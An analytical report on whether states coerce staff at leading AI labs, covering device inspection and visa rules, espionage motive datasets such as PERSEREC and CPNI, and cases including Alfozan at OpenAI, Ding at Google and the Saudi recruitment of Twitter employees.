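Kirill Parubets, a Russian programmer who had lived in Ukraine since 2020, returned to Russia in 2023 to sort out documents. In April 2024 officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, searched his home in Moscow and accused him of sending money to Ukraine. He spent 15 days in custody.

Parubets said that officers beat him and forced him to give them the password to his Android phone. They wanted him to inform on a contact in Ukraine, and they threatened him with life in prison if he refused. After his release he collected the phone from the FSB's headquarters and noticed an odd notification and an application he had not installed.

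Parubets took the phone to First Department, a Russian legal aid group, which shared its findings with the Citizen Lab, a spyware research group at the University of Toronto. In *Something to Remember Us By* (December 2024), they reported that an app on the phone was a doctored copy of a real call-recording app. It could track the phone's location, record calls and keystrokes, and read messages from encrypted apps. Much of it resembled Monokle, spyware that the security company Lookout had linked in 2019 to a Russian government contractor. Parubets has since left Russia.

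Parubets is the only source for what the officers said to him, but other researchers can examine the spyware. The evidence linking it to the FSB is circumstantial but strong, because the agency had the phone and its password just before the spyware was found.

Getting an insider to hand over information is one of the hardest steps in coercing her, and spyware removes it. An officer who has the engineer's unlocked phone for an afternoon might install spyware that collects her messages to colleagues and her login codes for as long as she carries the phone, even if she has refused everything he asked. A personal phone will not contain model weights, but it might well show who has access to them and what those people complain about in private.

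### Device inspections in China

Article 25 of China's 2023 Counterespionage Law lets state security officers examine the phones and other electronic devices of "relevant" individuals and organisations during counterespionage work. In April 2024 the Ministry of State Security issued detailed procedures, which took effect on 1 July.

Under Article 40 of the ministry's rules on administrative enforcement, officers can inspect a device without involving a judge. They normally need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above, and they must draw up an inspection notice. In an emergency, they can inspect the device on the spot once the head has approved it and they have shown identification.

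The ministry has said that inspections apply only to people and organisations connected with counterespionage work, not to ordinary travellers. It was responding to foreign reports that China would start searching every visitor's phone. Its reading of the rules is reasonable, and nobody could search the phones of tens of millions of visitors anyway. But it offers little reassurance to a frontier lab employee, because the same ministry decides who counts as connected with espionage.

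Order No. 841 also lets immigration officers at the border require travellers to provide documents and "electronic data" when checking their identity and reason for travel, and travellers must cooperate. The article does not mention unlocking a phone, and Song and Guan expect officers mainly to compare passport, travel and household records. But an officer could ask an engineer to prove her job by showing her work email, and she would then have to either break her employer's rules or refuse the officer's request.

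### Visa rules that send people home

Some engineers would avoid these risks by not going home, but US visa rules can make that difficult. A visa lets someone travel to the US border and ask to enter. Once in the country, she can work lawfully long after it expires, as long as her employer keeps her work status current. The State Department has generally issued Chinese citizens the H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, for a year at a time, while the status itself is usually granted for three. An engineer who arrived two years ago may therefore be living legally in San Francisco with an expired visa. She needs a new one only if she leaves and wants to come back.

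Until 2025 she could often apply on the way, at a US consulate in Canada, Mexico or Europe. On 6 September 2025 the State Department told applicants for temporary visas to interview in the country where they are citizens or residents, with rare exceptions for reasons such as medical emergencies. The engineer is a resident of the United States, where the department does not ordinarily issue H-1B visas. A small pilot there in 2024 was open only to people whose earlier visas came from consulates in India or Canada. Unless she is also a resident of another country, the rule requires her to interview in China.

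Under the rule, if she chooses to attend a conference in Paris or a wedding in Sydney, she must also travel to China. She cannot be sure how long she will be there, because consular officers may send applications from people who work in sensitive technologies for extra checks that last weeks or months. The department also ended most interview exemptions in autumn 2025, so she has to appear in person.

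A worker with an expired US visa can usually visit Canada or Mexico for up to 30 days and return, provided she does not apply for a new visa there. Permanent residents need no visa to return, and people with a pending green card application can often get a separate travel document. But workers born in China may wait years before they can file the final green card application, because US law caps the number of green cards for people born in any one country. J-1 scholars bound by the two-year return rule need a waiver before they can move to an H-1B without going home.

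The September 2025 notice lets Russians and Iranians interview for US visas outside their home countries, where the United States has no regular visa service. The designated places include Astana and Warsaw for Russians and Dubai for Iranians. This made little practical difference to Iranians, because a presidential proclamation that June had suspended nearly all their visas. The notice gives Chinese citizens no alternative location, because the US consulates in China are open.

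## How often does coercion appear in known espionage cases?

Coercion seldom appears in known espionage cases. In the main American dataset, it was the chief motive for five of 209 people, and all five began spying before 1980. It is not among the five main motives in a British study of 120 insiders. But both studies include only people who got caught, and a threatened insider may be harder to catch than a paid one.

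### Americans who spied, 1947 to 2015

Since the 1980s, the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept a database of Americans who spied. Its first report, in 1992, covered 117 people. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209.

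The database includes people convicted of espionage, or of a lesser offence after a plea bargain. It also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if there was clear evidence against them. Coders used press reports, biographies and published case histories to assign each person one main motive and, where the evidence supported it, further ones. Herbig calls these judgments subjective. "Coercion" in the database covers both blackmail and threats to relatives, and "divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States.

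The table counts people by main motive. The figures in parentheses also include people for whom the motive was secondary.

| Began spying | People | Money | Divided loyalties | Relatives abroad | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 30 (41) | 15 (17) | 36 | 5 (7) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 (58) | 13 (18) | 18 | 0 (2) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 25 (37) | 24 (30) | 31 | 0 (2) |
| All | 209 | 102 (136) | 52 (65) | 85 | 5 (11) |

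Coercion played some part in 11 cases, or about 5 percent. *Treason 101*, a US government security training text, also describes recruitment by coercion as rare among known American offenders.

Herbig attributes the decline in coercion after 1979 to the loss of two kinds of leverage. The fall of the Berlin Wall ended communist control over the relatives of many people in the West, and growing acceptance of homosexuality made it less useful for blackmail. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because coercion had already almost vanished among people who began spying in the 1980s, and the Wall stood for nearly all of that decade. With so few cases, the drop could also be partly chance. Even if Herbig is right about Eastern Europe, her explanation does not apply to a researcher whose parents live in Chengdu or Tehran.

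The overall share also understates how often intelligence services use threats when they do the recruiting. About 60 percent of the 67 people who began after 1990 volunteered, so they didn't need to be coerced. Family or friends recruited some of the rest, and foreign intelligence services recruited the remaining 16 or so. If both of the people with coercion among their motives were in that last group, threats played a part in about one in eight of those recruitments. That rate is more relevant to an engineer whom an intelligence officer has already contacted, although it is based on only two people.

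PERSEREC has since moved on to a broader subject. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers publicly known cases from 1985 to 2017 in which people removed Defense Department resources, so it is not a direct continuation of Herbig's series.

### Why foreign ties are not coercion

Someone with a brother in Shanghai might spy because she wants China to succeed, because her brother introduced her to a man who pays well, or because an officer threatened her brother. The family tie is a reason for sympathy in the first case and a channel of contact in the second, and it is used to coerce her only in the third.

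Ben-Ami Kadish's case is an example of sympathy as a motive. He was born in Connecticut but grew up in British Palestine, and later worked as an engineer at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey. Between 1979 and 1985 he took home about 150 classified documents, which an Israeli official photographed in Kadish's basement. Kadish took no money, and told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

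A mutual friend introduced Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman from Taiwan who became a US citizen, to a man in China who worked for the government there. Kuo later bought secrets from two American officials. Herbig judges that he acted mainly for money and secondarily out of loyalty to China. William Sebold's case, from 1939, is still the clearest public example of a relative being used as a hostage.

Treating every foreign relative as a sign of coercion would overstate coercion about eightfold in the PERSEREC data. Of the 209 Americans, 85 (41 percent) had relatives abroad. Only 11 of the 209 had coercion among their motives, so at least 74 of the 85 did not. Among those who began after 1990, at least 29 of the 31 with relatives abroad had no recorded coercion.

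PERSEREC's 2008 report found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens with foreign attachments, and so more likely to act from divided loyalties. This trend makes it easier to mistake foreign ties for evidence of coercion. The report links these ties to allegiance, which a person can feel towards a country whose officials have never threatened anyone she knows.

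The figures also do not show that people with relatives abroad are likely to spy, because Herbig gives no comparable figure for employees who had the same access but did not spy. She attributes the rise in divided loyalties partly to the growing number of people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs, and partly to counting more kinds of offence, including breaches of export law and acting as a foreign government's agent. People who commit those offences nearly always have foreign contacts.

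### British insiders

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which advised organisations on security, studied 120 insider cases from a range of industries and reported in 2013. Digitalisation World's *The insider threat* gives the main motives:

- financial gain, 47 percent
- ideology, 20 percent
- desire for recognition, 14 percent
- loyalty to friends, family or country, 14 percent
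- revenge, 6 percent

These percentages add up to 101 because of rounding, so if the coders treated coercion as a separate category, it can have been the main motive in no more than one or two cases. But they may have counted it as loyalty, since an insider who hands over files because police have visited her father is, in a sense, acting out of loyalty to her family. The "loyalty" category holds about 17 cases and mixes all three roles that a relative can play.

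The British cases are also a poor match for the American ones. They cover insider acts, which include sabotage, theft and leaks to competitors, and many such acts involve no foreign government. A low share of state coercion among them would be unsurprising, however often foreign intelligence services used coercion.

British officials do warn employers about coercion. *Understanding insider threats* (2015), a leaflet now published by CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority, lists "fear or coercion" alongside financial gain, revenge or notoriety, and ideology, but gives no figures for any of them.

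The number of coercion cases found also depends on what coders mean by a motive. *Understanding Insider Threat* (Nurse, Buckley and colleagues, 2014) presents a model of insider attacks built from 80 cases, some from CPNI, and tested on 99 more. It treats coercion, like dismissal or divorce, as an event that can push an employee towards an attack, and records the motive separately. Under that scheme, a threatened employee who also accepts money could be recorded as having a financial motive. The 99 later cases added further triggers, including loyalty to friends or family and cultural pressures.

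The way researchers collect cases can also hide threats. *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (Whitty, 2018) drew on 99 British cases through interviews with investigators, managers and co-workers who knew the insider. These people can describe an employee's debts, drinking or grudges, but they are much less likely to know about a phone call from a frightened parent abroad.

### Chinese espionage cases and who gets charged

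The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington keeps the best-known count of Chinese espionage cases. It lists 224 publicly reported instances directed at the United States since 2000, but does not record why people took part. The count leaves out spying on American companies inside China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. According to EESC, a Lithuanian research centre, 69 percent of the instances date from after 2012.

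An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), listed 152 instances. Where CSIS could identify the actor and intent, 45 percent of the actors were Chinese military or government employees and 30 percent were private Chinese citizens. The second group would include private citizens whom an officer had threatened as well as those who wanted money. The survey is therefore useful for judging how much China spies, but not for estimating how often it coerces people into spying.

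Alex Nowrasteh's 2021 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts the people whom the authorities identified as spies in the United States from 1990 to 2019. The annual chance that a person would commit an espionage-related crime and be discovered was about one in 2.2 million for the foreign-born and about one in 13.1 million for native-born Americans. Both rates are very low, though the foreign-born rate is about six times as high.

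Most of the offences in the database have little to do with the situation of a researcher under pressure. The US government was the victim in 83 percent of instances, and about two thirds of those were breaches of arms-export law, so more than half of all the offences are arms-export offences. Many of the 84 Iranians in the database had broken the US embargo on Iran. Cases of foreign-born traders who ship aircraft parts for profit do not help to estimate the risk to a foreign-born engineer whose mother is under threat.

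Any count of defendants also reflects whom investigators choose to look at. Andrew Kim, a law professor, examined charges from 1997 to 2015 under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 trade-secrets law, and inferred defendants' backgrounds from their names. People of Chinese heritage made up 17 percent of defendants before 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. About one in five defendants of Chinese heritage was never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. The increase in their share might reflect more theft for China, closer scrutiny of Chinese Americans, or both, but it doesn't measure coercion.

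Case histories give more detail about motives than these counts do. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, former intelligence analyst Darren Tromblay's 2025 review for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, describes more than a dozen cases of Chinese economic espionage. Tromblay says that insiders acted "for patriotism or profit", and none of the accounts mentions a threat to a thief's relatives. Yu Long, for example, who tried to take documents on fighter-jet engines to China, had written that he wanted to help the country develop its own aircraft engines. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and later Boeing, wrote to a Chinese institute in about 1979 to volunteer his services.

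Chung's letter is strong evidence because he wrote it at the time, when he was not trying to persuade a judge. But court records are likely to contain more evidence of loyalty than of fear. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An email about serving the motherland helps prove this, while evidence of a threat would mostly help the defence.

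One case in the review may have involved pressure. In 2013 a Chinese intelligence officer from Jiangsu province gave malware to an employee of a French aerospace company, who used it to infect the company's computers. The same service also obtained information from the office's computer security manager. Both men worked in Suzhou, within the service's own territory, where refusing was much harder than it would have been in San Francisco. Tromblay does not explain what persuaded them.

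### What intelligence services say about coerced sources

Intelligence officers have long included coercion in their list of methods, usually called MICE, for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

MICE lists the reasons a person might spy but not how common each one is. It also puts two different situations under C. A diplomat whom an officer has photographed with a lover is trying to protect a secret, whereas the engineer's father has no secret, and the officer who visits him is threatening harm that the family has done nothing to invite.

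Randy Burkett, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, thought that such labels miss how recruiters win people over. In Herbig's summary, he used six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. A recruiter might start with a small favour, which makes the target feel obliged to return it. The exchanges can then grow until they involve sensitive information. Herbig cautions that a favour tends to produce some favour in return, but not necessarily espionage.

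Burkett's six principles do not include threats, though an officer can use threats alongside them. Under the principle of commitment, the engineer is likely to find the officer's second request harder to refuse if she agrees to take his next call. A researcher who later coded the case from their friendly messages might well record her motive as ingratiation (a wish to please), which was the main motive for 19 of the 209 spies in Herbig's data.

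Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used an approach much closer to Burkett's account than to blackmail. A Nanjing university working with Xu invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk and asked him to cover very specific technical subjects. Xu then took over contact with him under a false affiliation and asked him to copy a company file directory onto a hard drive for a meeting in Europe. Belgian authorities arrested Xu when he arrived. ITIF's account mentions no threat.

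East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had far more power over its informants than any foreign service has over an engineer in California, but its 1979 recruitment directive still put political conviction first. The other two approaches were appealing to personal interests and using compromising material to make people want to redeem themselves. Historians who have studied the files, notably Helmut Müller-Enbergs, have found that the Stasi recorded most informants as acting from conviction, and that outright blackmail was much less common.

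Officers prefer willing sources because they volunteer what they notice, while a blackmailed source has reason to offer as little as possible. But Stasi officers wrote the files that describe their recruits as willing, and a willing recruit reflected better on them than a frightened one. East Germans also knew they might lose a job or a university place if they refused the Stasi, so many of these recruits may have felt they had little choice.

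### Who is missing from the datasets

For AI labs, the most serious gap in PERSEREC's database is that it includes only American citizens. Herbig therefore left out Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese national who carried documents from New Orleans to Beijing for Kuo and received an 18-month prison sentence. The database would also exclude an engineer on a work visa, whose parents and siblings are more likely to live in her home country.

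The count also leaves out people who resist. Sebold became an FBI double agent, so he would not have counted as a spy even if the database had gone back to 1939. An engineer who tells her lab about the officer's call will not appear in any criminal case either.

Some people who comply with coercion also never appear in known cases. Nurse and colleagues note that many insider attacks go undetected and that companies keep others quiet to protect their reputation. Employees often do not report approaches either. In an experiment by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, employees received three increasingly direct messages from a fake recruiter, modelled on real messages from foreign adversaries. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* gives a reporting rate of no more than 39 percent. The messages did not threaten anyone's family. Such a threat might make people more likely to seek help because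 it alarms them, or less likely because they fear for their relatives.

Coerced spies who pass on secrets may be harder to find than willing ones. Investigators look for sudden wealth, among other signs, and a coerced spy may receive no money. Volunteers in Herbig's most recent group most often started by contacting a foreign embassy, which can bring them to the attention of the FBI. A coerced insider does not need to do this, because an intelligence officer has already contacted her. On the other hand, she probably has no training, and she may feel guilty enough to confess.

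Even when a coerced spy reaches court, her stated motive is hard to trust. A defendant facing a long sentence has a reason to invent a threat, while one whose parents are still within the intelligence officer's reach has a reason to deny a real threat and tell the judge she needed money. Herbig tries to avoid self-serving accounts by preferring evidence from the time of the crime to explanations given after an arrest. This works well for most motives but less well for a spoken threat, which may leave no trace until the defendant mentions it.

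### Correcting for undetected cases

A simple calculation shows how much these gaps could matter. Of the 67 Americans who began spying after 1990, two had coercion among their motives and 65 did not, so the known share is 3 percent. Suppose the authorities catch 40 percent of willing spies but only 10 percent of coerced ones. Both rates are invented. The true numbers would then be:

- willing spies: 65 ÷ 0.40 = 162.5
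- coerced spies: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20
- coerced share: 20 ÷ 182.5 = 11 percent

The two detection rates affect the share only through their ratio. Rates of 80 and 20 percent would also give 11 percent, but would imply half as many spies in total, detected and undetected.

| How likely coerced spies are to be caught, compared with willing ones | Coerced share of all spies |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 1.5% |
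| Equally likely | 3% |
| A quarter as likely | 11% |
| A tenth as likely | 24% |
| One thirty-third as likely | 50% |

Coercion would therefore account for half of all cases only if coerced spies were about 33 times harder to catch than other spies, which is hard to believe. Investigators find some spies through an accomplice's case or because the intended recipient turns them in, and those routes would expose coerced spies too. A share of 10 or even 20 percent is more plausible.

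The result is also sensitive to coding mistakes. If one of the 65 spies coded as willing was really acting under a threat, the share in the worked example rises from 11 to 16 percent.

Even 20 coerced spies among all American citizens over the 26 years would be fewer than one a year. This calculation leaves out failed attempts at coercion, which could be far more numerous. It also leaves out noncitizens, and estimating the share of them who were coerced would require a set of cases with motives coded as PERSEREC did for citizens.

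## What do known cases inside technology and AI companies show?

In the best-known cases at American technology companies, employees stood to gain money, status or a better job, and none of the reported court filings describes a threat to them. The clearest threat to a technology worker came in Moscow in 2021, from agents who wanted Google to remove an app and did not ask for the company's trade secrets. Only one of these cases arose at a frontier AI lab, OpenAI, and it has not gone to trial.

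### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, became an engineering lead on OpenAI's product team in July 2025. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had lived in California since 2015, according to his LinkedIn profile, as summarised in The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). His job gave him access to the company's San Francisco headquarters, where executives use one conference room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials.

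Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 he hid a recorder in that room. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI's security team found it two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) lists some of the tasks prosecutors say he gave an AI chatbot, such as making the device record when someone spoke and encrypting its memory card. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. OpenAI fired him the same day and said it had no indication that he had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data.

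Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reported that they allege he uploaded some to Dropbox, had an AI tool transcribe them, and renamed the files by content. His phone also allegedly held pictures of a "strategic partnership" document marked confidential.

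If these allegations are true, he gained access to the company's plans because he could walk into a room. A lab that ranks its staff only by which files they can open would miss that kind of access.

Prosecutors wrote in a detention memo that he had exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he answered "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks" that listed finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.

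The two sides disagree about how his wife and son left the country after his arrest. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for their original tickets. After that flight was cancelled, a member of the Saudi military booked them one-way business-class seats to Qatar. The defence replied that the officer is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she plans to come back, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Chinese by ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. A relative's favour would be an innocent explanation for the second booking, but it would not explain why the Saudi government would have bought the first tickets.

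Prosecutors have not settled on a motive. They wrote that the engineer may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). His defence describes him as a curious tinkerer, and he denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. Investigators counted 540 recordings on one device and said dozens captured OpenAI meetings, so most may have nothing to do with the company. That would fit the defence's account, but an interest in gadgets does not as easily explain transcripts sorted by date and subject.

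As reported in the news, none of the filings alleges a threat. The royal flattered Alfozan and offered him work. When the royal asked Alfozan when he would leave OpenAI, Alfozan said he would stay until his stock vested, and the friendly messages continued. Alfozan probably would not have put the royal off for the sake of his shares if he had feared the consequences of refusing.

Prosecutors have charged a Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Later that month prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Judge Alex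 Tse, who had ordered him held in October, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. Both statements can be true, because an employee may hold such material for his work.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, arguing that his contacts with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee, and the court set a hearing for 3 December, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has described the case as a matter of national security. Prosecutors may add charges, but the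 current one does not depend on a foreign government's involvement.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. From May 2022 he copied confidential material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Over about a year he took more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer.

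The evidence tying him to the Chinese state concerned what he planned to do with the material. In late 2023 he applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also said he meant to help two state-controlled organisations. Proving economic espionage did not require them to show that any official had asked him for anything.

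A Chinese AI company offered Ding about $14,800 a month, an annual bonus and stock, according to the indictment as described in Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported that the offer, to be chief technology officer, came within weeks of the first theft. He therefore seems to have started copying before he had the offer, perhaps to make himself worth hiring. He also founded a company in China and became its chief executive, and he told Google about neither job. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work.

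Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with theft of trade secrets alone, then added economic espionage charges the following year. His lawyers argued that the documents could not be secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco rejected that argument and convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

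Ding's case is the best evidence here of how AI technology leaves a company, because a jury has tested it. The prosecution described someone closer to an ambitious founder who expected the state to reward him than to a spy directed by an officer, so the word "espionage" can mislead.

### Two Twitter employees and Saudi Arabia

The clearest example of a government recruiting technology staff in the United States comes from Twitter, now called X, which is not an AI company. Ahmad Abouammo managed its media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. They could use their logins to see users' private details, including email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and dates of birth.

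According to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019), Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded two Twitter employees to look up people who had criticised the Saudi government between November 2014 and May 2015. Prosecutors say one of them, Alzabarah, went through more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, after meeting a Saudi official in Washington. A security service can use account details to identify an anonymous critic and then find the critic's parents, so the two men were helping Saudi Arabia to threaten others.

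The inducements for Abouammo were a luxury watch and cash. Prosecutors said that Alzabarah also acted for money and other benefits, and that he found work serving the Saudi government soon after returning to Saudi Arabia. They described no threat to either man.

Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen, so the Saudi government could have pressured him. Abouammo held American and Lebanese citizenship, according to The Chronicle's *Prosecutors block the pretrial release of Washington man accused of spying*, and Saudi Arabia had no obvious way to coerce him. Saudi officials seem to have approached both men in much the same way. Two cases are too few to prove that Saudi Arabia prefers payment to coercion, but a state may find it easier to pay an employee even when it could coerce him.

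When Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah about his searches in December 2015, he left for Saudi Arabia the next day and resigned by email on the way. American prosecutors charged him in 2019 but have not been able to try him. Abouammo stayed in the United States, and in 2018 he gave FBI agents a false invoice to explain one of the payments. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, among other crimes. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. He appealed as far as the Supreme Court, which agreed to consider only whether prosecutors had tried the invoice charge in the right place.

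An employer who looks only at passports would put Alzabarah in the same category as the engineer whose father was visited by a polite officer, even though Alzabarah found refuge in his home country and she is most exposed in hers.

### Google's chip secrets and Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted three Iranian-born engineers in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi worked at another company that designs processors for phones. All three had access to confidential chip designs through their jobs.

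Prosecutors allege that they copied files on processor security and cryptography, some of them Google's, and moved them to personal devices, to one another's work devices and to Iran. Google's security systems flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then allegedly signed a statement that she had not shared its confidential information. In December 2023, the night before she and her husband flew to Iran, she allegedly took about two dozen photographs of his work screen. A device linked to her allegedly opened the photographs while they were there.

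The link to the Iranian state is weak. The charges are conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, none of which requires that a foreign government requested or received the material. A person might take files abroad to keep working on holiday or to give them to someone. The public allegations do not show which happened here, and they give no clear motive, such as greed, loyalty or fear.

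The case is relevant mostly because other Iranian scientists, such as Omid Kokabee, say officials pressed them to work for the state. A couple travelling to Iran with chip designs would be an obvious target for the same pressure. But that is an inference from other people's accounts, and treating it as evidence against these three would be unfair.

### The ultimatum to Google's executive in Moscow

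In September 2021, shortly before Russia's parliamentary elections, agents came to the Moscow home of Google's most senior executive in Russia. The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that they gave her 24 hours to have an app removed or go to prison. The app, from the movement of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, showed voters which candidate in each district had the best chance of beating the ruling party.

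Google moved her to a hotel, where she checked in under a false name, hoping that the other guests and hotel security would make her safer. The same agents, who company officials believed were from the FSB, came to her room and told her that time was running out. Within hours, people in Russia could no longer download the app from Google's or Apple's store. Apple's main representative in Moscow had had a similar experience.

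The agents threatened the Google employee to make the company act, and Google's concern for her safety made the threat effective. Her access hardly mattered, because they did not need her to open a file or deceive anyone. No court has examined the episode, so the evidence is the Post's reporting, though the sudden disappearance of the app from both stores supports it.

The threat worked under conditions that an officer pressuring an engineer in California would not have. The executive was in Moscow, where the agents could arrest her that evening. They could check whether Google had obeyed by searching its app store. They did not need secrecy, because frightening the company served their purpose as well as frightening the employee. Google could end the matter by removing one app, whereas one demand for trade secrets tends to lead to another.

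Officials can also get help from a company's local staff without any reported threat. In December 2020 American prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, who worked for the video-meeting company Zoom as its liaison with Chinese security agencies. They allege that he helped shut down online meetings commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and invented violations of Zoom's rules to justify the shutdowns. Jin was in China, where American police could not arrest him and where refusing his own government's security officials would have been difficult.

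### What four American cases can establish

The table leaves out Jin, because his work was to deal with the security agencies.

| Person | Where they worked | Reported inducement | Reported threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan | San Francisco | A job in Saudi AI, tickets for his family | None |
| Ding | California | A senior post, salary and stock in China | None |
| Abouammo | San Francisco | A watch and cash | None |
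| Alzabarah | San Francisco | Money and other benefits, later a job | None |
| The Ghandali sisters and Khosravi | San Jose area | None | None |
| Google's executive | Moscow | None | Prison within 24 hours |

The only person in the table who was reportedly threatened was also the only one working in the country making the demand. No one in the American cases reported a visit to a relative, an intelligence officer citing a legal duty, a penalty for breaking a contract, or an exit ban. Most of the inducements were things a rival company might offer, so early contacts are hard to tell from a job search. Alfozan's messages about a post in Riyadh would have looked unremarkable without the recorder.

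Four separate cases are weak evidence of how common threats are. If one in five cases of this kind involved coercion, which is about the highest rate the older espionage figures made plausible, four cases chosen at random would include no coercion about 41 percent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). If half of all cases involved coercion, the chance would be about 6 percent. The American cases are therefore evidence against threats being the usual method, but they cannot show whether threats are rare or fairly common.

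These cases came to light because they left traces that could be detected, so they are not a random sample. Security staff found a device behind a television. Google learned that Ding had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, and its systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's downloads. An employee who answered an officer's questions during a call with her father would leave none of these traces.

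## How plausible is state coercion of staff at leading AI labs?

State coercion of staff at a leading AI lab is plausible but probably uncommon, because a state that wants a lab's secrets usually has easier ways to get them. Threats make more sense when a model is unreleased, when money will not tempt the employee, or when the state has few other methods. A worked estimate of the chance that a threatened employee hands over something important is a little under 1 percent a year, but it could be much higher or lower under different assumptions.

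### A state's five options

A state security service that wants to know how a San Francisco lab trains its models can hack the lab, copy a model's behaviour through the lab's public product, hire staff away, or pay or threaten an employee. The table gives rough judgments of each method, based on known cases and expert testimony.

| Method | Cost | Risk of exposure | Reliability | What it yields |
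|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Skilled staff, many already on the payroll | Moderate, with no agent to arrest | Depends on the lab's defences | Weights, code, documents, messages |
| Copying through the public service | Fees and fake accounts | High, but the usual penalty is a closed account | High | Training data, from released models only |
| Hiring staff away | Salaries and research money | Almost none, since hiring is legal | High for what the person remembers | Know-how, once |
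| Paying an employee | Money and an officer's time | Prosecution of the employee | Fairly good, because the employee wants the deal to last | Whatever the employee can reach, repeatedly |
| Threatening an employee | Very little money | The employee may go to the FBI | Poor, and hard to check | The same in theory, usually less in practice |

Chinese companies already copy models on a large scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and 23 million to Moonshot. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, a volume that one coerced engineer could not match. When Anthropic closed accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to others.

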